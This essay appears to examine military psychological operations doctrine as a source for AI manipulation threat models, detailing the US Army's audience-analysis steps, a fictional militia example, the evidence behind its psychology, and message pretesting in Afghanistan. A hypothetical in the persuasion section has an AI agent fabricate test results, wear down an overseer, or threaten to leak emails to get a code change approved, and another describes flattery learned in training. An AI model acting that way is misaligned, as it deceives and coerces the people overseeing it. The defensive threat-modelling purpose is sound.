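# Military psychological operations doctrine as a source for AI manipulation threat models

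## Psychological operations doctrine and AI threat models

Psychological operations are planned military activities to influence the attitudes and behaviour of foreign audiences. The familiar example is a leaflet that explains to enemy soldiers how to surrender, but these operations also use radio programmes, loudspeakers, text messages and talks with town elders. Armed forces set out their methods in doctrine, which is standing guidance that commanders follow unless exceptional circumstances justify departing from it. The public parts of this doctrine cover how to choose an audience, find out what motivates it, test a message, and check afterwards whether anyone behaved differently.

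Researchers who study AI risks want to know how an AI system might manipulate the people who use or supervise it, and how anyone would notice. To work this out, they build threat models, which are structured accounts of who or what could cause a harm, to whom, by what steps, and where someone could detect or stop it. Psychological operations doctrine is a plausible source for these models because it breaks influence into steps. But officers wrote it for human staffs working on foreign populations, often in war, so it may not fit a chatbot.

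### What the doctrine covers

*Joint Publication 3-13.2*, a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual for all the US armed services, defines psychological operations as planned operations that convey "selected information and indicators" to foreign audiences. They are meant to influence the audience's emotions, motives and "objective reasoning", and through these its behaviour, in a way that suits whoever runs the operation. The audience can be hostile, neutral or friendly, but it must be foreign. When the same units put out safety messages inside the United States after a natural disaster, the activity has a different name. The Joint Chiefs count an air strike that frightens people as a psychological operation only if its main aim was to influence them.

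The Joint Chiefs divide the work into seven phases:

1. Planning: staff draft a programme with objectives, possible audiences, and themes to stress or avoid, and send it up for approval.
2. Target audience analysis: analysts study approved foreign groups or individuals, asking how open each is to influence and whether it could do what the operation needs.
3. Series development: staff design a set of messages and actions for one audience and one objective.
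4. Product development and design: they make the individual items, such as a poster or a radio spot, and check that the audience understands and accepts the argument.
5. Approval: the unit's commander, and then higher staff, review the series.
6. Production, distribution and dissemination: units make the items, ship them and deliver them.
7. Assessment: planners look for changes in the audience and adjust the series.

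The order is looser than the numbering suggests, since analysis and assessment continue through the whole operation.

The U.S. Army's *Influence Process Activity* (2024), a technical manual that sets out audience analysis in eight steps, includes a case that illustrates the doctrine's vocabulary. Adolescents in a rural area collect explosives from unexploded shells and bombs to sell on the black market, and some of them die doing it. The psychological objective is the change in behaviour that an operation seeks, in this case safer conduct that reduces casualties. The target audience is the individual or group selected for influence, here the adolescents. A supporting psychological objective is the specific, countable act wanted from one target audience, here fewer attempts by the adolescents to collect explosives.

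Analysts then have to judge whether the adolescents can do what is wanted and how much it would matter if they did (achievability). They also have to identify vulnerabilities, which are any characteristics, motives or conditions that can be used to influence the adolescents. A vulnerability need not be a weakness; it could be a need for money or a wish to keep a younger brother safe. Analysts must also judge how open the adolescents are to influence toward this one behaviour (susceptibility) and how well a message can reach them through media they use and trust (accessibility).

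The later phases involve a few more terms. A psychological action is a deed, not a message, carried out for its psychological effect. A pretest is a trial of a message on a sample before release. A measure of performance counts what the influencer did, such as leaflets dropped or classes held. A measure of effectiveness tracks changes in the audience, such as the number of adolescents killed while collecting explosives.

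The US Joint Chiefs and the Army have disagreed over some of these terms. In the 2014 joint publication, the Joint Chiefs replaced "psychological action" and "psychological objective" with "military information support operations objective". The Army kept the older terms in 2024, explaining that a unit that measures itself against the newer kind of objective learns only about its own performance. For example, a unit can fully meet an objective of informing villages about explosives even if the adolescents' behavior does not change.

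### Names and documents

The US military has changed the name of psychological operations more often than it has changed the activity. In 2010 the Pentagon replaced the term with "military information support operations". The old term sounded threatening, according to Federal News Network's *Army Nixes Psy-Ops* (2010), and a military spokesman thought the new one better described leaflets, broadcasts and loudspeaker messages. In 2017 the Army restored the old name for its soldiers and units. The Army Times' *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back* (2017) attributed the change to confusion, because "military information support" described what the soldiers did but not who they were.

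The whole department followed on 2 December 2025. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), a memo from the secretary to senior leaders, restored the old name with immediate effect and repeated the established definition almost word for word. It set the end of fiscal year 2026 as the deadline for full implementation and ordered a revision of the governing instruction, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016). That instruction is a controlled document, so the department might not publish the revised version.

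The Army has been merging its psychological operations and information operations specialists into a single branch. For a time the effort was called "Information Warfare", a term for which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) had found no official US government definition. *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026), written by an Army public affairs officer in a personal capacity, reported that this label too had reverted to "Psychological Operations".

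The joint publication is public, but it is probably no longer in force. The Black Vault, an online archive, hosts a copy titled *JP 3-13.2, Military Information Support Operations, dated 21 November 2014*. A web page for the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-13* (2023) still listed the publication in February 2023, but by 25 March 2025 it had been dropped from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of current manuals. The chart instead lists a Joint Publication 3-53 on military information support, which only holders of a government access card can open. This manual probably replaced JP 3-13.2, since it covers the same subject, though the chart does not mark it as the successor. (It is easy to confuse with an older, public Joint Chiefs manual on psychological operations, also numbered 3-53.) The broader joint manual on information, issued in September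 2022, is also closed, and a Pentagon spokesperson told the news site DefenseScoop that there would be no public release.

The Army has been more open. In February 2024 it approved its audience analysis manual, Technical Manual 3-53.11, for public release and also released its *Tactical Psychological Operations Detachments and Teams Guide* (2024). The audience analysis manual is one of a planned set of six, and the Army put it first because it saw the most serious gap in doctrine there. The other five, an overview and volumes on planning, preparing, executing and assessing, were still in the publication process that month. FAS's *Army Intelligence and Security Doctrine*, an unofficial catalogue last updated in July 2024, listed only the audience analysis volume from the set, and the rest do not appear to have been released publicly since. Readers therefore have recent, detailed public guidance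 on understanding an audience, but must rely on the 2014 joint publication for approval, delivery and assessment.

NATO has its own doctrine, Allied Joint Publication 3.10.1, which the British Ministry of Defence has put online with national additions.

The U.S. Army's *Psychological Operations Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (FM 3-05.301, 2003) often comes up in discussions of the subject, but it carries a notice limiting distribution to US government agencies and their contractors, along with instructions for destroying it. Several websites host the manual, but that does not amount to public release. The 2024 manual covers audience analysis in more current terms.

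### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

People who study AI need to distinguish four kinds of influence before they can use the doctrine: rational persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion. Suppose an AI system has written a change to a company's software, and an overseer (a person who rates, reviews, approves or can correct an AI system's work) must approve it. If the system presents test results that the overseer can check, and the overseer approves because the results are good, that is rational persuasion. If the system invents the results, that is deception, because it causes a false belief. If the results are accurate, but the system sends them at the end of a long shift with repeated reminders that colleagues are waiting, and the overseer gives up checking, that is manipulation. Manipulation works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, and in this case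 it involves no false statements. If the system threatens to publish the overseer's private emails, that is coercion, which leaves the overseer able to reason but adds a penalty for refusing.

Real cases mix these categories. Manipulation often relies on deception. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative merely because it is emotional, since a frightening warning about a real danger gives a person a good reason to act. Some AI developers, including Google DeepMind, test for a narrower category, which they call harmful manipulation.

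The joint definition of psychological operations lists emotions, motives and objective reasoning together as things to influence, without separating manipulation from other kinds of influence. The activities that the Joint Chiefs list include telling civilians which areas to avoid, which is plain information, as well as lowering the morale of enemy soldiers and supporting military deception. The treatment of "propaganda" has also changed. FAS's *DoD “Clarifies” Doctrine on Psychological Operations* noted that joint doctrine adopted a negative definition of the word in 2010, and the Joint Chiefs deleted the entry four years later. Showing that some AI behaviour resembles a psychological operation therefore does not establish that it is manipulative, which requires a separate look at how the influence worked on the person.

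The moral setting also differs. The joint publication quotes the historian Philip Taylor, who asked whether it is really less acceptable to persuade a brain than to shoot it. That is a fair question for a soldier under fire. A person asking a chatbot for advice faces no such threat, so manipulating them cannot be defended as the milder alternative.

### Three sources of AI manipulation

Threat modelling comes from computer security. A useful threat model identifies the source of the harm, the people exposed to it, the access and abilities the source needs, the steps that lead to harm, and the points where a defender could see or interrupt them. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, did something similar for influence campaigns. It published a framework for recognising and assessing them, backed by a knowledge base of methods that analysts had observed.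 Psychological operations doctrine describes how the influencer plans the work. If that plan calls for audience data or a pretest, a defender can watch for data collection or small trial runs.

How useful military psychological operations doctrine is for AI threat models depends on where the manipulation comes from, and AI systems add possible sources that the doctrine's writers had no reason to consider.

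In the simplest case, a person uses an AI system as a tool. The person still picks the audience and the objective, while the system drafts messages or sorts data. All seven phases can remain recognisable but run faster and with fewer staff. Armed forces are also moving towards this use of AI. Wasickanin describes a new Army qualification course that uses AI to help produce solutions quickly. A defender looks for the operator by examining accounts, requests to the model and outgoing messages.

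Manipulation can also arise from training without anyone planning it. If a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval, and some users rate flattery above correct answers, training will strengthen the flattery. Nobody has analysed an audience or written down an objective, and there is no operator to identify. A defender can still inspect which responses earned reward and from which users, ideally before the system is released to the public.

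The remaining source is an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. It may influence a person because that person stands in the way of the goal, as the overseer did in the software example. Something like planning can then happen inside the system during a single task, and the evidence for it is in the record of the system's actions and any reasoning it writes out. The audience may be one individual, and military practice has been shifting in that direction too. By Wasickanin's account, the Army's course used to concentrate on messages to large populations and now trains students to influence an enemy commander's next move.

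Manipulative behavior can come from instructions and training at the same time. A company might instruct a sales agent to raise subscription renewals and build it on a model that training has made prone to flattery. Removing the instruction would leave the flattery in place, so a threat model should treat the two sources separately.

### Applying a manual to AI

In *Mechanized Propaganda*, Brad N. (2026) applies this doctrine to AI by updating the five tasks in the counterpropaganda chapter of the restricted 2003 field manual: detection, analysis, vulnerability assessment, counterpropaganda development and dissemination. In this version, for example, detection means intercepting a campaign before it spreads, and analysis means forecasting behaviour rather than interpreting messages. Brad N. also worries that, because foreign and domestic audiences share the same platforms, tools built against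 foreign influence will shape debate at home and could drift into controlling it unless there are firm barriers.

That worry deserves attention, but the paper has limits as a threat model. It covers campaigns that states and other organised actors run with AI, not chatbots that flatter their users or agents that might manipulate their overseers. Its abstract describes systems that act in under a second across whole populations, but gives no measurements of their effect on beliefs. The paper also relies on the only manual discussed here that the Army did not clear for release.

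Another, more general objection to borrowing from doctrine is that a manual shows what planners intend, not what works. The record supports this objection. FAS's *Psychological Operations Test Military Aptitude* quotes a 2004 Army evaluation of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which found that psychological operations had produced "much less than expected and perhaps less than claimed". In the 2024 manual, the U.S. Army concedes that attempts to predict human behaviour have often failed, and tells its analysts to state how uncertain their forecasts are.

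The success stories in the joint publication are weaker evidence than they appear. In the summer of 2012, a small US team helped produce five radio messages in Guatemala to support a joint operation against drug smuggling. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report good effects within weeks, including a change in the smugglers' routes and less propaganda against the United States. But military and police forces were hunting the smugglers at the same time, which alone could have made them change routes. The account includes no comparison with a place that did not hear the broadcasts.

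I think the objection defeats one use of the doctrine and leaves another standing.

 

The manuals cannot be used to estimate how often manipulation succeeds or how large its effects are. A list of steps is still useful to defenders, because failed attempts also leave traces. But the manuals' categories could be wrong. If what planners call a vulnerability does little to predict who changes their mind, defenders who look for it will be watching for the wrong thing. Only experiments and field measurements can show whether the categories predict persuasion.

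## Choosing a target audience in the US Army's militia example

The U.S. Army teaches most of its audience analysis through an invented militia, the Nashburg Martyr Brigade. The brigade is part of the Red Tribe and is the main group behind attacks in the south. The Red Tribe is one of three tribes in a district where coalition troops and a provisional government are trying to keep order. The commander wants a safe and secure environment. Planners turn this into the psychological objective of reducing sectarian violence, and give the analysts a list of possible audiences, the Red, White and Blue Tribes. In the manual's first seven steps, the analysts work from that list to an argument that might persuade one particular group, and in the eighth they set out how to tell whether it worked.

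### From three tribes to one group of fighters

A whole tribe is too broad to analyse, so the analysts ask who is committing the violence or is likely to. The Army calls these people primary actors, and here they are the tribes' militias. The analysts then ask who influences the militias. These secondary actors include clerics, tribal leaders, political groups and the fighters' families. In an election, the primary actors would be the people who might vote, and the secondary actors would be anyone who could persuade them to vote or not to vote.

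Both lists still need breaking down into audiences specific enough to study, and the Army sorts these into four categories. Organisations, such as unions or military units, have members who share a purpose and hear much of the same information. Members of demographic sets, such as factory workers between 21 and 35, share certain characteristics but may have little else in common. Leaders are hard to persuade, but persuading them can have very large effects. The Army's example is the secretariat of North Korea's ruling party. Key communicators are people whom an audience trusts for information and opinions, and they need no formal position. A teacher or someone with a large social media following can be one.

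For the Red Tribe alone, this exercise yields a list of three militias, four clerics and a religious council, four sheikhs and three political groups. The Army further divides the Nashburg brigade into its leader, full-time fighters and reserve fighters. Most of the example concerns the reserves.

Each audience needs its own supporting psychological objective. The Army wants the reserve fighters to desert and the brigade's senior leaders to order an end to the violence. As printed, the order covers only violence against members of the Red Tribe, which is probably a mistake, since the brigade is itself a Red Tribe militia. Analysts have to check that they could count the act and that someone collecting information in the field would know what to look for, and desertion meets both criteria.

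The Army also warns analysts not to confuse a behaviour with its outcome. Planting fewer bombs is a behaviour, while a fall in casualties is an outcome that could have other causes. The Army doesn't follow this warning in its own example of adolescents collecting explosives, where it sets fewer casualties as the psychological objective.

### Could the fighters desert, and would it matter?

Analysts start rating achievability by assessing how much control the audience has over its own actions. A reserve fighter can physically leave the brigade but may not feel able to, because the leaders have so much power over its members. The Army considers perceived control as well as actual control, since people try harder at things they believe they can do.

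Barriers to desertion can be physical, political, economic, legal, social or psychological. The brigade's leaders will demand that deserters come back, and other members may force them to.

The analysts also estimate effect size, the Army's term for how much the act would contribute to the objective. In the example, fighting between Red and White militias makes up 90 percent of the violence, so persuading every Blue militia to stop completely could remove at most 10 percent of it. The Army would therefore rate the Blue militias well below the others, however easy they were to persuade.

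The ceiling is a useful check, but it holds only if one group's violence doesn't affect another's. The Army expects desertions from the Nashburg brigade to demoralise other Red militias inspired by the brigade's success, and so to reduce attacks elsewhere. It doesn't allow for similar effects from the Blue militias. If their attacks provoke reprisals, stopping them could reduce violence by more than 10 percent.

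Analysts rate achievability on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means very achievable, 4 achievable, 3 moderately achievable, 2 minimally achievable and 1 not achievable. A 0 means they have too little information to judge. If the score is 2 or below, they should consider stopping and choosing another audience. The reserve fighters score 3. They can leave, and violence in the south would probably fall a good deal if they did, but the brigade might force them to return.

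### Why the fighters fight

Analysts have to explain a behaviour before trying to change it. They fill in a chart listing what the audience does now, the conditions that lead to it, and its consequences. The Army's sample chart covers the same reserve fighters, but the behaviour listed is making and planting roadside bombs rather than belonging to the brigade.

Some of the causes are external. Someone is offering the fighters large sums to plant bombs, about 30 percent of them are unemployed, and two years of drought have left people hungry and angry with the government. Others are internal, such as the beliefs that the Blue Tribe takes all the well-paid jobs and that the local security forces are pawns of the coalition. Analysts should cite a source for each entry where possible, such as an intelligence report or a newspaper article, and label any assumptions.

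The Army sorts the consequences of a behaviour into three kinds. Positive consequences make the behaviour more likely to recur. A militia fighter earns $500 for each bomb that goes off, almost a month's wages, and gains standing by avenging wrongs against the tribe. Negative consequences, such as capture, injury or remorse, make the behaviour less likely. Secondary consequences fall on other people, as when coalition forces respond to attacks with more patrols. The Army also expects immediate consequences to influence behaviour more than distant ones. It gives the example that many people smoke, which harms them years later, but very few will walk a tightrope, where a fall would harm them at once.

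Vulnerabilities come only after all this, in the fourth step, and the Army divides them into four kinds:

- Motives, which are either primary (food, water, safety) or secondary, meaning learned, like the wish for money, revenge or self-rule. Primary motives usually override the others.
- Cultural factors, for instance whether people think of themselves mainly as individuals or as members of a group.
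- Demographics, where a characteristic such as age or schooling strongly affects how people feel or behave.
- Symbols that already mean something to the audience. They can backfire, since a religious image may cause offence when outsiders use it.

By this point the Army has decided what it wants the fighters to do. Background research on a population goes on all the time, but a characteristic becomes useful only in relation to a particular act. In the Army's example, religion might strongly affect how a group votes but have almost no bearing on whether its members enlist. For threat models, this means that a file on somebody's fears and needs is stronger evidence of an influence attempt when whoever keeps it also has a specific act in mind and is collecting the information that bears on it. The file alone is not evidence, because a doctor or a charity might keep the same one.

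### Six stages on the way to deserting

Analysts also estimate how close the fighters already are to deserting, using what the Army calls the hierarchy of psychological effects. It has six stages: awareness of the desired act, understanding of it, a favourable attitude towards it, a preference for it over the alternatives, an intention to do it, and the act itself. A person who has registered to vote, for example, has reached the intention stage. Planners aim each part of a campaign at the next stage and move on when enough of the audience has reached it.

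The reserve fighters know about desertion and understand it, but they feel neutral about it. Government forces are weak, so staying in the militia carries little risk, and the fighters see no benefit in leaving. The Army suggests changing that with searches, more checkpoints, and large rewards for anyone who reports militia activity. Fighters would then have more trouble moving around, and the people near them might become less welcoming.

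Very little of this is persuasion. A checkpoint leaves a fighter's reasoning intact but makes it harder to stay in the militia, so it is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Elsewhere in the manual, the Army describes coerced compliance as the least enduring kind of behaviour change, because people tend to return to their old behaviour once the threat is gone.

### How open the fighters are to deserting

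Susceptibility, the fifth step, depends partly on what the fighters already believe. The Army calls their current position their anchor. The latitude of acceptance is the range of behaviours around the anchor that fit their beliefs well enough for them to accept. A zone of non-commitment, where they neither accept nor reject a behaviour, lies beyond that, followed by a latitude of rejection. A message too close to the anchor changes nothing, and one too close to the latitude of rejection also fails, so planners aim between the two and try to move the audience a little at a time. Hardship can widen the latitude of acceptance. For example, people who would normally be ashamed to beg or search rubbish for food may accept both when they are hungry enough.

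The fighters' beliefs conflict. Their culture prizes revenge and regards the attacks as justified, but their religion treats forgiveness as a virtue, and they are angrier about particular wrongs than about other tribes as such. The Army places desertion in their zone of non-commitment, leaning towards rejection, and names loyalty to the tribe as the greatest barrier. That judgement is weakly supported, because the entry on tribal loyalty in the sample chart of causes is an assumption based on past election results. People who vote for their own tribe's candidates may still be willing to leave its militia.

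Next the analysts compare the risks and rewards as the fighters see them. Former comrades might attack a deserter, who would also lose income, prestige and perhaps the goodwill of neighbours who support the militia. In return, government and coalition forces would not kill or imprison the deserter, who could go home to family and a job.

Analysts also have to consider whether the fighters will think about a message. For this, the Army uses the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. The model describes a central route, where people weigh a message against what they already know, and a peripheral route, where they accept it without much thought, perhaps because they trust the person it comes from. The Army thinks the central route takes more work for everyone but produces more durable results.

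A person can take the peripheral route without being manipulated. For example, a patient who follows a doctor's advice without reading the research is using a sensible shortcut. The doctor would be manipulating the patient if they used that trust to stop the patient from checking something that mattered.

In another of the Army's examples, a community is too short of food to attend to messages about roadside bombs. The Army proposes delivering food on condition that the roads are free of bombs, which gives people a reason to listen and makes the supplier more believable. The recipients can follow the reasoning, but the offer depends on their hunger, so it would be odd to call it rational persuasion.

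The susceptibility scale combines reward, risk, beliefs and credibility:

| Rating | Reward | Risk | Fit with beliefs | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, very susceptible | High to moderate | Low | Consistent | High |
| 4, susceptible | High to moderate | Moderate to low | Mostly consistent | Medium to high |
| 3, moderately susceptible | Moderate to low | Moderate to low | Somewhat consistent | Medium |
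| 2, slightly susceptible | Low | Moderate to low | Somewhat consistent | Medium to low |
| 1, not susceptible | Low | Moderate to high | Not consistent | Low |

The Army gives the reserve fighters a 2, but they do not fit that row well. The risk of attack by former comrades is more than moderate, which suggests a 1, while the reward of staying alive and going home is more than low, which suggests a 3 or higher. A 2 may be a fair compromise, but the manual has no instructions for cases where the four columns disagree, and another analyst could defend a different number.

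Planners can still target fighters who score low, but the Army recommends starting with psychological actions and smaller objectives and saving the main argument for later. Early messages should stay close to what the fighters already believe and come from highly credible sources. Planners should also approach other audiences that influence the fighters, which brings the analysis back to the secondary actors from the first step.

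### The Minister of Agriculture

In the sixth step, accessibility, the Army switches its example from the militia to a group of Red Tribe landowners, whom it wants to grow food instead of drug crops. It lists ten people or organisations that might speak to them and ten channels that could carry the message, and rates the credibility of each from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

The Minister of Agriculture understands the long-term economics better than most, but the landowners think government officials are part of the problem, and the minister scores 1. The head of the farm workers, the leader of the tribal council and a land development charity all score 3. The Army therefore suggests that the minister appear with the charity on regional television news, which also scores 3. US forces score 1 as well. The Army would confine them to highly credible channels until their reputation improves, although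 one of the four channels it picks, a public stage in the market, scores only 2.

The arrangement with the minister could serve honest or dishonest ends. If the minister's figures are right, the charity is helping the landowners hear good advice they would otherwise have dismissed, but its reputation would also make wrong figures harder to question. Credibility ratings do not distinguish between these cases, since they measure how much the audience trusts a source, not whether the source deserves that trust.

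Analysts must also find out how many people a channel reaches and how often. Counts of television sets or followers can mislead, because 25 people may watch a village's only set, and an account's follower count is not the number of people who see its posts. People's reasons for using a channel also matter, because somebody who turns on the radio for music may ignore a serious message. The Army considers repetition essential, but too much can damage the credibility of both the speaker and the channel.

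### The main argument

The seventh step combines the act and the vulnerabilities in a sentence of the form "engaging in X will result in Y". X is the act the Army wants, and Y is something the audience needs or wants. For the landowners, the sentence would say that growing legal crops will bring a good income and a stable future for their families. It is the conclusion the Army wants the audience to reach, not a slogan. The Army then supports it with facts and further reasons.

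The Army never writes a main argument for desertion. It keeps the reserve fighters as the target audience but changes the act to reporting roadside bombs. The main argument is then that reporting them will lead to law and order and the withdrawal of coalition troops, which appeals to several things the fighters want, including jobs and an end to the foreign presence. The change avoids the hardest part of the example, because a fighter can report a bomb without openly abandoning the militia.

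One of the supporting arguments is that bombs killed over 150 civilians in six months. If the figure is accurate, citing it is rational persuasion. Another is that coalition forces will not leave until the bombs stop. That may also be accurate, but the coalition decides when it leaves, so the influencer is citing a condition it set itself. A fighter who accepts this argument is responding to pressure as well as to evidence.

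### Two scores and no formula

The reserve fighters score 3 for achievability and 2 for susceptibility, and the manual contains no rule for combining the two scores. The Army describes achievability as one factor in deciding which audiences to prioritize when resources are scarce, and leaves its analysts to weigh the factors.

The rule the analysts choose for combining scores could change the result. The Army does not rate the brigade's senior leaders, but suppose they scored 5 for achievability, because they can order the attacks to stop, and 1 for susceptibility. Adding the two scores would rank the leaders above the reserve fighters, 6 to 5, while multiplying them would put the reserve fighters ahead by the same margin. Neither method has much justification, because a step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as a step from 4 to 5.

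A 2 on the achievability scale is a reason to consider giving up on an audience, while a 2 on the susceptibility scale only means that more preparation is needed.

The Army calls its credibility ratings estimates and compares audience analysis to tracking a storm, where the forecast improves as more data arrive. But weather forecasters see every day how far off they were, while a team that runs one campaign against one militia has far fewer chances to correct its ratings and may never learn whether a 2 should have been a 3. FAS raised a more basic problem with real operations, which is that the people running them have often lacked a clear understanding of their audience's values.

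### How well the borrowed psychology holds up

The manual's references are all military publications, so a reader cannot tell where its psychology came from or how well tests have supported it.

The Army has changed Petty and Cacioppo's theory somewhat. *Communicating information on nature-related topics* summarises the original theory as saying that people take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think a message through. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes the experiment that made the theory influential, in which the personal relevance of a message affected how much the source and the arguments mattered. The Army also starts from motivation and ability, but it then makes the route depend largely on the source, so that people accept what a trusted source tells them and think harder about a distrusted one. In the original theory, trust in a source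 is mainly a shortcut for people who are not thinking hard anyway.

The difference matters for the reserve fighters because deserting could get them killed, which gives them a strong reason to think carefully. If the original theory is right, a trusted cleric may get them to listen, but they will still want to know who will protect them.

The Army's view of how long attitudes last is closer to the theory. *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media*, a review of research on messages that discourage drinking, gives the standard prediction that attitudes formed through the central route last longer and are a better guide to behaviour.

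Tests of the two routes have had mixed results. Simply Psychology's student guide *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the central prediction that an argument's quality matters more to people who are thinking about the argument. It also reports the criticism that the theory is flexible enough to be hard to disprove.

Large replications have been less encouraging. The Many Labs 3 project, with 2,365 participants, repeated a classic study that had found argument strength matters more to people who enjoy thinking. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference did not reliably depend on how much they enjoyed thinking. Defenders of the theory blamed the procedure and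 obtained the expected result with a revised one. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then ran the revised procedure in nine places with 1,219 people. They also found the effect, but it was much smaller, and they could not show that the revised procedure worked better than the original.

In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World*, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues used a replication analysis to question the theory's relevance to advertising. In *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, participants judged how strongly a fictional character should believe a claim. Good arguments and reliable sources both raised their ratings, and did so about equally whether or not the character had thought hard. This is weaker evidence against the theory because nobody was trying to persuade the participants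 themselves.

These studies give planners good reason to prefer strong arguments to weak ones, but much less reason to think anyone can predict which route a particular audience will take.

The idea of a latitude of acceptance comes from social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. In that theory, people whose identity is bound up with an issue find fewer positions acceptable, a description that would fit a tribal militia. Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias*, studied why people find a message about climate change more persuasive when its source is on their own political side. A feeling of oneness with the source helped explain the effect, which supports the Army's preference for tribal leaders over ministers. The importance people placed on their political identity made no consistent difference. The experiments did not measure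 latitudes, so they do not test the Army's three zones.

Rules about matching sources to messages can also fail to replicate. An earlier experiment had suggested that experts persuade better when they sound unsure and non-experts when they sound certain. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* records a 2024 replication that found no such pattern. Sounding certain helped experts a little and made no clear difference for non-experts. The Army's pairing of weak sources with strong channels is a similar claim, and the manual contains no data to support it.

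The six-stage ladder has the longest history and the weakest support. It closely resembles a model that Robert Lavidge and Gary Steiner published in 1961 to explain how advertising leads to a sale. Barry's *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects* lists the 1961 model's stages as awareness, knowledge, liking, preference, conviction and purchase. Lavidge and Steiner allowed for buyers who climb several steps at once. Barry traces the idea back through several decades of earlier sales models, almost none of which anyone had tested. In 1966 Kristian Palda found little evidence that changes in awareness must come before a purchase rather than after it.

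*How Advertising Works* (Vakratsas and Ambler, 1999) reviewed more than 250 articles and books and found little support for any fixed order of effects. It also found that consumers' response levels off after about three exposures to an advertisement, which fits the Army's warning about repetition better than its endorsement of it. *Advertising's sequence of effects on consumer mindset and sales* (Valenti, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) analysed seven years of data on 178 brands of everyday goods and found that effects do tend to come in sequence. But the sequence varied between brands, and the most common one began with feelings rather than knowledge.

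Some of the researchers in Barry's history thought that the order of the steps depends on how much a decision matters to the person making it. A ladder that begins with understanding may suit a grave decision, such as deserting a militia, better than a trivial one, such as choosing a shampoo. Even so, a fighter might leave because the checkpoints have become unbearable, and decide only afterwards that leaving was right. Planners watching for a change of attitude would have seen no progress before the fighter left.

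Research on changing behaviour also raises doubt about whether the lower stages are worth so much effort. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, brought together meta-analyses from many fields and ranked the things that campaigns try to change. Knowledge came last, with general attitudes and beliefs not far above it. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* gives a similar ranking, in which the largest effects came from improving people's access to what they need, from social support and from habits. Its overall estimate is an odds ratio of 1.70, meaning the odds of the desired behaviour were about 70 percent higher with an intervention. These studies concern behaviour that benefits people or society, and a campaign by a foreign army would probably do worse.

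The first three rungs of the Army's ladder, awareness, understanding and attitude, are close to the bottom of those rankings. The practical advice in the militia example, which an analyst could give without using the ladder, targets factors that rank higher. If fighters stay because leaving is dangerous and their neighbours respect the militia, then protecting deserters and winning over the fighters' families address access and social support.

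## Testing and approving messages in Afghanistan

Audience analysis gives planners an argument that might persuade a particular group. Before releasing a poster or radio message based on that argument, the unit should pretest the message and get permission to use it. US forces did both in Afghanistan, and enough of the record is public to compare the doctrine with what happened.

### What a pretest should establish

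The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 publication has two sentences on pretests. The first makes it a key task to evaluate whether the audience understands and accepts a message's arguments. According to the second, a pretest also helps lay the foundation for testing the series again after delivery. The publication doesn't specify how many people to ask, how to find them, or how bad the results must be before designers must revise a poster.

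The Department of the Army's *Psychological Operations* (1979), a field manual now stamped obsolete, fills some of this gap. In its clearest example of a pretest, staff show a planned message to a panel of prisoners of war and ask them whether it is believable. The prisoners also point out wrong terms and customs that the writer has misunderstood. The same chapter recommends opinion polls, interviews with local opinion leaders and the study of captured letters, mostly for judging messages after release. The Army considered polls fairly reliable but warned officers not to assume that the results exactly matched people's views.

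Prisoners may be good at spotting clumsy phrasing, but they are a poor guide to whether soldiers who are still fighting would believe the message, because they have already surrendered or been captured and their captors are asking the questions. Psywarrior's *Propaganda Planning Process*, a guidance page on a hobbyist website, recommends testing on a cross-section of the target audience or, failing that, on the people most similar to it. It also rules out testing the same people before and after a message is released, presumably because anyone who has already discussed a poster with soldiers is more likely to remember it.

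Testing also takes time. The Army thought leaflets written for a particular situation usually worked better than standard ones, but units could print and test standard leaflets long before they needed them.

### Pretests in Kandahar

*MISO Product Testing in a Non-Permissive COIN Environment* (Hancock, 2017) describes message testing during a counterinsurgency. Captain Brian Hancock, who served in Kandahar with an Army psychological operations company, reports that testing was often one of the first things units dropped when they were short of people. Understaffed detachments were covering areas twice the size they were designed for, and their paperwork sometimes omitted the test questions.

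A random sample needs a list of names to draw from, and Afghanistan rarely had usable voter lists or census data. Soldiers therefore mostly questioned everyone who passed a particular spot, which Hancock calls an accidental sample. Sometimes they set quotas instead, such as 100 rich, 100 middle-class and 100 poor people.

A full test had three stages. The unit's interpreters judged the draft first, one at a time so that they would not settle on a group opinion. At least one of them had usually helped to write it. Next, a panel of experts, including cultural advisers, State Department staff and a field commander, judged it. Finally, soldiers took the draft to members of the target audience. The process took a week or more, so most tests left out the experts and sampled whoever was easiest to reach near headquarters.

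Emergencies left even less time. When about 400 prisoners escaped from Kandahar's Sarpoza prison in April 2011, neither the full test nor the shortened one could produce results before insurgents put out their own account. In the most rushed cases, a translator from outside the unit took a quick look at the draft. The commander then had to decide how much risk to accept.

Hancock advises against testing messages in the shops and dining halls on military bases, because local staff there work for the coalition and merchants say whatever might help them make a sale. But he recommends testing at companies that supply the coalition with translators and other services, whose employees also depend on it for their wages. He also recommends detention centres and security checkpoints where Afghans wait, among other places. People in all these places had some reason to please the soldier asking the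 questions.

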